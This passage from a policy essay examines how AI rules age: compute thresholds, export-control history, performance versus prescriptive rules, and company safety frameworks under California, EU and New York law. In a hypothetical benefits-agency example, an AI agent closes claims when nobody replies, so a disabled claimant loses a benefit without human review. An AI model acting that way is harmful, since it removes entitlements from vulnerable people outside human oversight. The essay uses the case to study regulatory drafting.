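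Reinforcement learning is partly a problem of which computation to count, and the EU has largely dealt with that. The AI Act counts "cumulative" computation, and one of its recitals includes methods meant to improve a model before deployment. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the computation for its R1 model on reinforcement learning. Leaving that out would understate the total, but by much less than training computation grows in a year.

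The more serious problem is that the later phase can add a great deal of capability for little computation. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then keep improving it this way, or reuse one old model again and again. Erben and colleagues say this would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", though in 2025 they saw no sign that developers had stopped scaling up. Computation is also an unreliable guide to how well a model does any single task, although it closely tracks how well the model predicts text and more loosely tracks its average score across many tasks. That matters if the worry is a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

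Test-time compute is harder to fit into a rule about training. Erben and colleagues leave it out of the threshold because it is used after the developer has finished the model. This makes sense for a duty that falls on developers, but a customer can then get considerably more out of a model without changing its official compute figure. Synthetic training data raises a similar difficulty. A large model can write training examples for a smaller one, and under the accounting Erben and colleagues propose, the compute used to write them generally doesn't count towards the smaller model's total.

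These gaps matter less if the number is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler and the California report both favour using it to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide how dangerous they are. The AI Act partly works this way. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users. But a filter saves work only if it flags a manageable number of models, so the crossing-time problem remains. Bommasani and colleagues also want regulators to be able to replace the metric, as well as the value, when the metric's link to risk weakens, though computer export controls show that this can take a long time.

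### Export controls on computers

From the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export computers above a set power limit to countries such as China, India and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. The limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rose from 1,500 to 2,000 for military buyers in 1996, with a higher limit for civilian buyers until 2000. It rose to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the limit had been revised seven times and raised nearly a thousandfold since 1993, with most of the changes in the previous two years.

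The law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by addressing three matters: whether foreign suppliers already sold computers that fell between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers might have, and how such uses would affect national security. GAO found that the justification for the 2002 increase addressed only the first matter, and did so poorly.

The administration had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and that these would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. It named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. The prediction had come from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase in August 2001. Officials at the Department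 of Commerce told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that the controls no longer worked anyway, because a buyer could link many weaker computers together. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that such clusters were less capable than a single powerful machine. The president's report to Congress did not discuss this disagreement, which was central to whether a per-machine limit still meant anything.

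GAO's criticism concerns the reasoning and doesn't show that the exported computers did harm. That would have been hard to know, because the United States could not monitor how buyers in China and elsewhere used many of them. GAO had also found earlier increases poorly justified. It suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the law before any further change, but Congress never imposed that requirement, and GAO found the administration's 2006 justification incomplete too.

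By 2002, officials and industry representatives had told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and did not properly reflect what modern computers could do. The government still kept changing the MTOPS threshold until 2006, when it replaced the metric with one called adjusted peak performance.

Notifying Congress added further delay. The law at first made each new limit wait 180 days after the president's report, and Congress later cut this to 60. The wait gives legislators time to object, but it is a drawback when the technology moves quickly. If the computation behind leading AI models grows fivefold a year, it more than doubles in 180 days and rises by about 30 per cent in 60.

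GAO's three questions would also be useful for AI thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks". Yet they describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood. Their argument is mainly about workload, since they want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That is a legitimate reason, but it is little evidence of what the models between the two thresholds could do. The higher threshold might not limit the workload for long either, since 24 models will have passed it by the end of 2026 on Kumar and Manning's median projection.

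### Thresholds that move with the leaders

A relative threshold avoids repeated amendments. The law could cover, for instance, any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model so far. The threshold would rise as the largest model grows, and the number of newly covered models should stay fairly steady.

Japan has used a relative standard for household appliances and cars since the late 1990s. Under its Top Runner programme, officials find the most energy-efficient product on sale in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain type, and base a target for the whole industry on it. Manufacturers have several years to bring the average efficiency of what they sell up to that target. Because a product that efficient is already on sale, rivals can't easily claim the target is impossible. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners beat their first targets,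 although some of that improvement would probably have happened without the programme.

Top Runner is only a partial model for AI, because its relative element determines what manufacturers must achieve. Every large manufacturer in a category knows that it is covered, and the next target gets stricter as the best product improves. A relative computation threshold instead determines who is covered, and it releases everyone else as the leaders advance. If computation at the frontier grows fivefold a year and the threshold is a tenth of the frontier, the largest model in the world today falls below the threshold after $\ln 10/\ln 5$, or about 1.4 years, though it is no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from a model's distance from the frontier.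 A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants early warning of new capabilities, but is much less suitable for one who wants to keep a known weapon-making capability under control.

The usual objection is that a company may not know in advance whether the law will cover it. Suppose the largest model so far took $10^{27}$ FLOP, so the threshold is $10^{26}$, and a company plans a model of $2 \times 10^{26}$. Before training finishes, a rival releases a model of $5 \times 10^{27}$. The threshold rises to $5 \times 10^{26}$, and the company has prepared for duties that no longer apply. Erben and colleagues put typical training runs at two to six months, which is long enough for this to happen.

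The threshold can only rise, though, because it depends on the largest model so far. A company that plans a model below today's threshold can therefore be sure of staying below it. The uncertainty may lead a developer to prepare for a duty that never applies, but it won't create an unexpected one. Wasted preparation is a real burden, particularly for a smaller developer, but a bearable one.

A bigger difficulty is that a company can't work out where the line is if its rivals don't disclose their training computation. In a summary from September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, as the largest known training run. That is barely more than its estimate for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Either the largest runs have nearly stopped growing or, more probably, developers have stopped publishing the details. A regulator would have to collect the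 figures in confidence and publish the resulting line. Kumar and Manning suggest that it could do this every three months, using the largest model at the start of each period. Developers might then choose what to disclose with the line in mind. For example, a company with one enormous model could report it promptly to exempt its smaller models from the rules.

The AI Act's absolute compute threshold is tied to a relative standard. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP creates only a presumption that it has them. As the most advanced models move further beyond that threshold, more providers above it can truthfully argue that their models no longer qualify. This makes the provision more durable than a fixed number alone would be, but someone at the AI Office has to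 consider each argument.

Regulators could keep a relative threshold predictable as Top Runner does, by deriving the number from the leaders and publishing it as a fixed figure well before it applies. Erben and colleagues similarly propose that regulators review the threshold about twice a year, or continuously through a dedicated expert body, and publish non-binding forecasts of where it is likely to go. A legislature could also write a schedule into the law, such as $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2027, rising fivefold each year after that.

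With such a schedule, a company could look up years ahead whether a planned model would be covered. But the schedule would depend on an accurate forecast of growth at the frontier. If the threshold started at a tenth of the frontier and rose fivefold a year while the frontier grew only threefold, it would reach nearly half of the frontier after three years. After about four and a half years, it would exceed the largest model in the world and cover nobody, unless someone had the power to correct it.

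## Prescribing the means, the result or the process

A threshold determines who has duties, but the drafter must also decide what those duties require. A rule for gas pipelines could name the type of valve an operator must install, limit how much gas may escape, or require the operator to run its own programme for finding leaks. If engineers invent a better valve, a rule that names the old one is immediately out of date, while a limit on escaping gas or a duty to look for leaks may not need to change.

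### Means, ends and the causal chain

Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, set out a classification from a US National Academies committee on which he served. A rule can command an action (a means) or an outcome (an end). It can also target either one link in the chain of causes that leads to a harm, or the harm itself. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of rule:

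| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One link in the chain | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| The final harm | Management-based: analyse the threats and run a safety programme | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A management-based rule counts as prescribing the means because it requires actions, such as analysing threats, but those actions are meant to make managers think about the whole problem.

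A rule that targets one link in the chain leading to a harm works only while the harm depends on that link. The invented chatbot rule fails once the danger comes from actions rather than answers. A general duty covers every route to the harm, including ones nobody has thought of, but it is vague, and its penalties usually come after something has gone wrong.

The committee found that some people say "performance-based" when they mean management-based, so a legislature that asks for "performance-based" AI rules may get a duty to file a plan rather than a duty to achieve a measurable result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies, lists other uses of the term. An agency might use a company's performance to decide how to spend its enforcement budget or which tier of rules applies, and people also use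 the term for judging the agency itself.

Even a rule about ends can differ little from a rule about means. In 1988 a US federal appeals court, ruling on a lawsuit over a vehicle without air bags, said that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, reply that the court perhaps lacked imagination, because carmakers may one day find infrared equipment cheaper than lights. Their paper comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Coglianese's account reconciles the two positions, because a rule about ends gives a company no more freedom than a rule about means if only one method can currently achieve the required end. The two wordings can therefore have the same effect when a legislature adopts them but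 very different effects several years later, if other methods have become available.

Performance-based rules also differ in how tightly they define the result. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants beside railway tracks. A loose rule requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check three feet with a tape measure, but that limit depends on someone's judgement about how much space today's trains need. The loose rule would remain valid if trains changed, although the railway and the inspector might disagree about what it requires.

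### What precision costs

Dickinson's distinction between rules and standards is independent of this classification. "Install lights" and "emit less than 50 grams" are both rules, though the first prescribes a means and the second a result.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice between them in terms of cost. Someone has to work out what the law requires in a given situation. With a rule, lawmakers do this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, companies, their lawyers and the courts do it again in each new case. Suppose a rule costs $R$ more to write than a standard, but each case costs $s$ less to settle. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases, $n$, is large enough:

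$$n > \frac{R}{s}$$

For example, if $R$ is €2 million and $s$ is €2,000 (both invented figures), the rule pays for itself after 1,000 cases. Speed limits are worth writing down because they apply so often, while a detailed code for accidents that happen once a decade usually isn't.

A rule that becomes obsolete after $T$ years, with $v$ cases a year, saves more than it costs only if $vTs > R$. At 200 cases a year, the rule above must last five years to break even. A rule on staircases that lasts 20 years would save €8 million for the extra €2 million spent on writing it. A rule on an AI technique that lasts two years would save only €800,000, so the legislature would have done better with a standard. *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, by Fon and Parisi, models how detailed laws should be, with European private law in mind. The published version, *On the optimal specificity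 of legal rules* (2007), treats obsolescence and the volume of litigation as central to the choice.

This calculation is still too kind to rules, because an obsolete rule usually stays in force until someone amends it. Suppose the amendment takes another $D$ years, and that each case decided under the obsolete rule does $h$ worth of harm. Over its whole life, the rule's net saving is

$$v\,[\,s(T+D) - hD\,] - R.$$

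Suppose the rule lasts two years before it becomes obsolete and $h$ is €5,000. At 200 cases a year, the rule loses money whether the amendment takes six months (a loss of €1.5 million) or three years (€3 million). At 20,000 cases a year, the rule saves €48 million if the amendment takes six months and loses €102 million if it takes three years. AI can increase the number of decisions very quickly, which strengthens the case for a precise rule if someone can amend the rule quickly and weakens the case otherwise.

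A legislature can also choose when to be precise. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* points out that lawmakers in highly innovative fields learn by waiting, and concludes that the less precise a law is, the sooner they should enact it. On this reasoning, a legislature could adopt a broad duty early and add detailed rules once it knows more. Someone must still be able to judge whether a company has met the broad duty, and New Zealand's building law shows what can happen when no one can.

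### New Zealand's leaking homes

A 1986 government review found that New Zealand's building rules were costly and left little room for cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with a performance-based system. It set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose how to meet them. A new Building Industry Authority worked out the details and issued "acceptable solutions", which builders could follow as a ready-made way to comply. Local councils or private certifiers approved the buildings, and the Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

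*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes what followed. From the mid-1990s, moisture problems appeared in apartment blocks and expensive houses with new kinds of seamless cladding. Reports and newspapers suggested that up to 18,000 homes might be affected. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Several large builders went into receivership. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance.

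The official inquiries found several causes. The building code lacked detail about keeping out moisture, and there were no approved methods for making a building weathertight. When builders used new claddings, neither councils nor certifiers could judge how the walls would perform. Many certifiers had too little training. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the result, which gave councils and certifiers a reason to be lenient.

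May doubts that performance-based regulation itself caused the leaks. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble under more prescriptive rules. But Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada updated its code, and US model code writers revised their requirements. He thinks the problem would probably have arisen under New Zealand's old rules too, but that officials would have caught it before it became a crisis.

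Both inquiries endorsed the performance-based approach, and New Zealand kept it. The Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority, required councils to be accredited before approving building work, and introduced a licensing scheme for builders. These changes dealt with who checks the result and whether they are competent.

The 1991 system covered the new claddings as well as the old, so it had not become outdated in the usual sense. This broad coverage was part of the problem, because nobody had to decide separately to allow the new ones. Paul Ohm's argument for wording that expires is stronger here than it was for the AI Act. A prescriptive rule that listed approved claddings would have forced someone to examine the new ones before builders put them on thousands of homes.

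### Adaptive headlights in the United States

The US standard for vehicle lighting shows that requiring a very precise result can also cause problems. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 authorised federal standards for vehicle performance. One of these, Standard No. 108, sets how bright a headlamp's upper and lower beams must be at fixed angles. It has also prescribed design more directly, and until 1983 it allowed only sealed headlamps in a few standard shapes.

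Adaptive headlights vary their beam instead of sticking to either pattern. A camera detects other vehicles, and the lamps darken only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers, so the rest of the road stays brightly lit. Carmakers were selling such systems in Europe by the early 2010s. Toyota asked the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, to permit them in 2013. NHTSA proposed an amendment in 2018 and adopted it in February 2022, after Congress had ordered it to act. Carmakers still could not sell their European systems unchanged in the United States, because the American tests were different.

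The standard's stated purpose includes safe driving in the dark, but that was not enough to permit the new lamps. A federal appeals court had considered that purpose in 1969, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Rhodes*. New Hampshire had banned cars fitted with an extra lamp called the Super Lite, and Chrysler argued that the federal standard overrode the ban because the standard governed safe operation in darkness generally. The court disagreed, holding that Standard 108 did not cover every light that helps people drive at night. The dispute was about the powers of states, but it illustrates a risk for drafters. If a document states a broad aim and then sets detailed requirements, courts and officials may treat only the detailed requirements as binding.

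The 2022 amendment limits the glare that reaches other drivers, and carmakers must meet those limits on a test track. The limits are closer to the harm the standard is meant to prevent, so they should suit more kinds of lamp than a fixed beam pattern does, though testing for glare on a track is harder than testing a lamp on a laboratory stand. The old requirement was still easy to check during the delay, but it had begun to keep a potentially safer product off the road.

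### When regulating by result works

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) concludes that performance-based rules work especially badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance. Officials at the 2002 workshop had similarly noted that a regulator can monitor smoke from a chimney continuously, but can't wait for nuclear accidents to find out whether a power station is safe. For rare disasters it has to rely on predictions, which often come from the company's own models. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company honestly interprets its models in the most favourable way. Participants suggested that design rules might be better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work.

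The same AI company may therefore need several types of rule. A regulator can measure an AI system's error rate on benefit claims by having experienced staff decide a sample of the claims again, but nobody can use this method to measure how often a model will help someone build a weapon.

Someone must also be willing to set a number. May cites a survey in which only 20 per cent of officials who help to write US building codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life for a risk analysis. AI regulators will probably be similarly reluctant to say how many wrong decisions are tolerable.

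Even a measurable target can be too narrow. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's short essay in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The first US test measured only whether children could open them. Many adults had trouble opening them too, so some left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a test for adults. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did on its emissions tests.

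Montgomery and colleagues accept that performance standards have drawbacks but argue that careful drafting can prevent many of them, whereas the rigidity of a design standard is inherent. They advise agencies to set attainable targets, to state who must test what and how often, and to estimate the likelihood of fraud. One of their examples is a US rule that requires the crew of a private spacecraft to demonstrate that they can withstand the stresses of spaceflight, but does not specify how many trials they need or how reliably they must pass. Montgomery and colleagues accept that a regulator may need to leave the measure open while a technology is new, but think the regulator should specify it once it knows what the test will look like.

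This is good advice, but agencies rarely do the preparatory work. The Mercatus Center's own review of 130 US regulations found only one with a reasonably complete plan for checking later whether it had worked. Precise tests can also bring back the rigidity that performance standards are supposed to avoid. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese, who says the testing requirements for US limits on nitrogen oxides from engines have become so elaborate that manufacturers employ teams of engineers to follow them.

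There is little evidence about which approach works better overall. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Coglianese knew of only two empirical studies of performance standards in 2017. One was May's work on New Zealand. In the other, Maximilian Auffhammer and Ryan Kellogg found that flexible federal rules on the content of petrol had not reduced ozone pollution, because the cheapest way to comply did little to reduce the compounds most prone to forming ozone. California's stricter rules named particularly harmful compounds and improved air quality. This is the clearest direct comparison available, and it favours the more prescriptive rule. But a rule that names dangerous AI techniques would need revising much more often, because the techniques can change within months and the chemistry of ozone doesn't.

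The few later studies that Montgomery and colleagues mention are also mostly discouraging. In one, strict limits on new diesel engines did little about the older trucks that companies kept on the road. But researchers often choose cases because something went wrong, as May did for one of his comparisons, so these studies don't show how often performance standards fail. Some official forecasts are more hopeful. In 2018, before any savings could be measured, the US railway regulator predicted that new rules moving passenger trains towards performance standards would save roughly $440 million to $840 million.

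Management-based rules have a mixed record as well. After an E. coli outbreak in 1993 killed four children, the US government required meat plants to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. Government laboratories also tested meat for Salmonella against an enforceable standard. For E. coli there was not enough science to set such a standard, so inspectors mostly checked that plants were doing their own tests. May reports that a ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat after another outbreak. Inspectors had failed to act, and many inspectors lacked the microbiology training to assess a plant's plan.

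A plant could revise its plan whenever its equipment changed, so the rule was very durable. But a duty to plan is of limited use if inspectors cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. AI regulators have the same problem with the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

### One duty of human oversight in three drafts

To see how the types age, imagine that a government agency uses an AI system to assess benefit claims, and that the legislature wants people to oversee it. Here are three invented drafts:

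- Prescriptive: A caseworker must read the file of every claim the system proposes to refuse, for at least ten minutes, and approve the refusal before it takes effect.
- Performance-based: Each quarter, independent caseworkers must decide a random sample of 500 refused claims afresh, without seeing the original decision. No more than 2 per cent of the refusals may be wrong.
- Management-based: The agency must identify how the system could harm claimants, assign trained staff to prevent this, and review its arrangements every year and after any significant change.

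Under the performance-based draft, an agency with an accurate enough system could comply without any human oversight of individual decisions. That is sensible if the purpose of oversight is to prevent wrong refusals, but not if the legislature believes that people deserve a human decision regardless of accuracy. The drafter has to decide what oversight is for before choosing a result to measure.

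Now suppose the agency starts retraining the model every month. Under the prescriptive draft, caseworkers still read each file, and an auditor can still check that they did. But the caseworkers may have learned where the old model often went wrong, and each new version can make that knowledge outdated.

The performance-based draft has a different weakness, because a quarterly sample mixes three versions of the model. If equal numbers of refusals come from each, and 1 per cent are wrong in January, 1 per cent in February and 4 per cent in March, the average is exactly 2 per cent. The agency complies, although the March version's error rate was twice the limit. Testing each version separately would reveal this, but a third of the sample is only about 167 claims. A version with a 2 per cent error rate would produce about three wrong refusals in a sample that size, so chance could easily decide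 whether it passed. The agency would need a full sample of 500 for each version, which triples the cost.

Under the management-based draft, how often the agency must review its arrangements depends on what counts as a "significant change". If every retraining counts, it must review them twelve times a year, but if none does, it may go a year without checking whether the arrangements still suit the model. A better draft would require the agency to test each new version before using it and to state in advance what test result would stop the release.

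The system might also become an agent that does more than recommend decisions. It would write to claimants for missing documents, check their answers and close claims when nobody replies. A disabled person who doesn't understand the letter would then lose the benefit without the system ever proposing a refusal. Neither the prescriptive nor the performance-based draft covers that person.

The legislature could avoid this by choosing a result closer to the harm. It could require, for example, that no more than 2 per cent of eligible applicants remain unpaid after 60 days. That would cover refusals, closed claims and long delays, whatever caused them. Checking this would cost more, because somebody would have to find people who had given up. The management-based draft already covers the agent's new actions, since it refers to harm to claimants in general. But it helps only if the agency notices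 the new danger or someone outside can point it out.

Finally, suppose the agency extends the system from one town to the whole country, and refusals rise from 200 a day to 20,000. At ten minutes per file, the daily reading would grow from about 33 hours, the work of about five caseworkers, to more than 3,300 hours, the work of nearly 480. The original staff would have six seconds per file. The prescriptive draft forbids such short reviews, but an agency short of staff would have a strong reason to let caseworkers leave files open on the screen while they did something else.

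The performance-based draft works much better at high volume. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, so a sample of 500 claims measures the error rate about as precisely for the whole country as for one town. But an error rate of 2 per cent now means 400 wrong refusals a day instead of four. If the legislature had accepted 2 per cent because an appeals office could correct four mistakes a day, that reason no longer holds. The management-based draft would let the agency concentrate its staff on the riskiest claims, but it would also let the agency argue that whatever oversight its resources allow is enough.

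The law could use human performance as the standard instead of a fixed error rate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that most human activities have no agreed performance metrics, and suggests requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The benefits agency would then have to show that its system wrongly refused claims no more often than caseworkers working unaided. The legislature would not have to pick a number, and regulators could demand more as AI improves. But the comparison needs caseworkers who still decide claims without AI, and after several years of automation the agency might have few left unless the law required it to keep some doing that work.

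A combination would probably last longer than any of the three drafts. The National Academies committee found that regulators of pipelines and offshore drilling use every type of rule. The North Sea regime, despite its different emphasis, has about as dense a set of rules as the American one. For the benefits system, the legislature could set a limit on unpaid entitlements, require the agency to test each version and look for new harms, and give every claimant the right to have a caseworker decide the claim again. The right to a new decision is prescriptive, but it doesn't depend on how the system works, so retraining the model or turning it into an agent wouldn't make it obsolete. The agency would still need enough caseworkers to honour that right, which could require a much larger budget after a hundredfold rise in claims.

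## Laws that make companies write and follow their own safety rules

The meat plants had to write a safety plan, but inspectors often couldn't judge it. Several recent AI laws take the same approach and add that the company must publish its plan and obey it. The plan is usually called a safety framework: a document in which a developer says which capabilities would make its models dangerous and what it will do about them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, treat such duties as a form of management-based rule and note that earlier scholars called the idea "enforced self-regulation". It works in four steps:

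1. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, and the developer decides what to write about each.
2. The developer must do what the framework says.
3. It must review the framework at set intervals and may change it at any time, as long as it reports the change and gives reasons.
4. If it breaks the framework, the authorities can act against it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that scores above 60 per cent on a certain virology test unless a filter blocks dangerous questions. Releasing such a model without the filter is then unlawful, even though the law doesn't mention the test. The company can update the rule within weeks when a better test appears, but it can also raise the threshold from 60 to 80 per cent the week before a release.

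### The duties in California, the EU and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This requirement applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

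The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its models and the risks of using them internally. The statute sets no thresholds of its own, and a company could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by describing a very small role for them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company changes its own text, so a change in the technology alone does not trigger the deadline. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) overstates this rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of a material change. However, the framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update,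 and the company must follow what it writes there.

The EU took a less direct route, with a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way for providers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) is more demanding than SB 53. In its framework, a company must divide each main risk into tiers, justify which risks it considers acceptable, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

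Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Signatories must give every update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The public may see much less, since signatories promise only to publish summaries "as necessary", according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

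New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature replaced the original bill with one close to California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) match California's almost word for word, except that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. New York also created an office within its financial regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office can write rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

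| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities can enforce from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Regular review | At least yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate | At least yearly |
| After a change | Publish text and justification within 30 days | Give the AI Office the full text within five business days | Publish text and justification within 30 days |
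| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In California and New York, a company violates the law if it breaks its own framework. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act, not the Code, so it would have to show that the company had failed to meet its duties under the Act. The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company covered.

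### Revising a framework in weeks

SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and another three to take effect. By contrast, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, four to six weeks apart. At their current pace, AI time horizons grow by about a quarter in five weeks and a hundredfold in two years.

Some of those revisions were technical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A legislature that had written either threshold into a statute would have needed a new bill to update it. The laws' wording should last longer because it refers to thresholds, safeguards and assessors in general terms and names no particular test.

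### How developers have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

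In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, Anthropic revised that level so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold its models. Anthropic said it would strengthen protection against them as it prepared for the next level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had relaxed the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The old wording may have required more than Anthropic had intended at that level, but the revision still weakened the duty, because such insiders had not become less of a threat.

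In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. According to PC Gamer, it replaced explicit references to pausing with softer terms such as "responsible development" and "iterative deployment". The new policy separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which are mainly a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's explanation was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on risks, but this had not happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the drafting, adds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.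 In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

The change corrected Anthropic's outdated assumption about its competitors but, more importantly, it removed the consequence that would have hurt the company most.

Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore be more cautious than its framework requires. However, Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas its old promise set out in advance when it would have to pause.

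OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk after safeguards and allowed the company to deploy only models rated "medium" or below. The April 2025 version instead allowed it to deploy models with "high" capability if their safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. This change was arguably a correction, because the old rating mixed a model's capability with the strength of its safeguards. But the new version also said that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, the clause weakened the duty, because OpenAI could now relax it in response to a competitor's conduct.

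Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found another change that the company's list of revisions had left out. OpenAI no longer required safety tests of its fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release their weights.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 said that if safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps to keep models from reaching dangerous levels of capability without them. The second version, in February 2025, added that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that some protections do society little good unless everyone with equally capable models applies them. That is true of security against theft, for example, because a thief can target the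 least protected developer. But if every developer waits for the others, none is bound, so this addition also weakened the duty.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked and said it would handle it through its usage policies and other rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Either company could be right, but a law that held each company to its own framework would penalize Google for failures on manipulation and not penalize OpenAI for the same failures.

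A law like SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. It would have required a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published one for version 3.0 straight away. The law may not even apply to the best-known document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put only what it is sure to achieve in the one the state enforces. Penalties for breaking a framework encourage this, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

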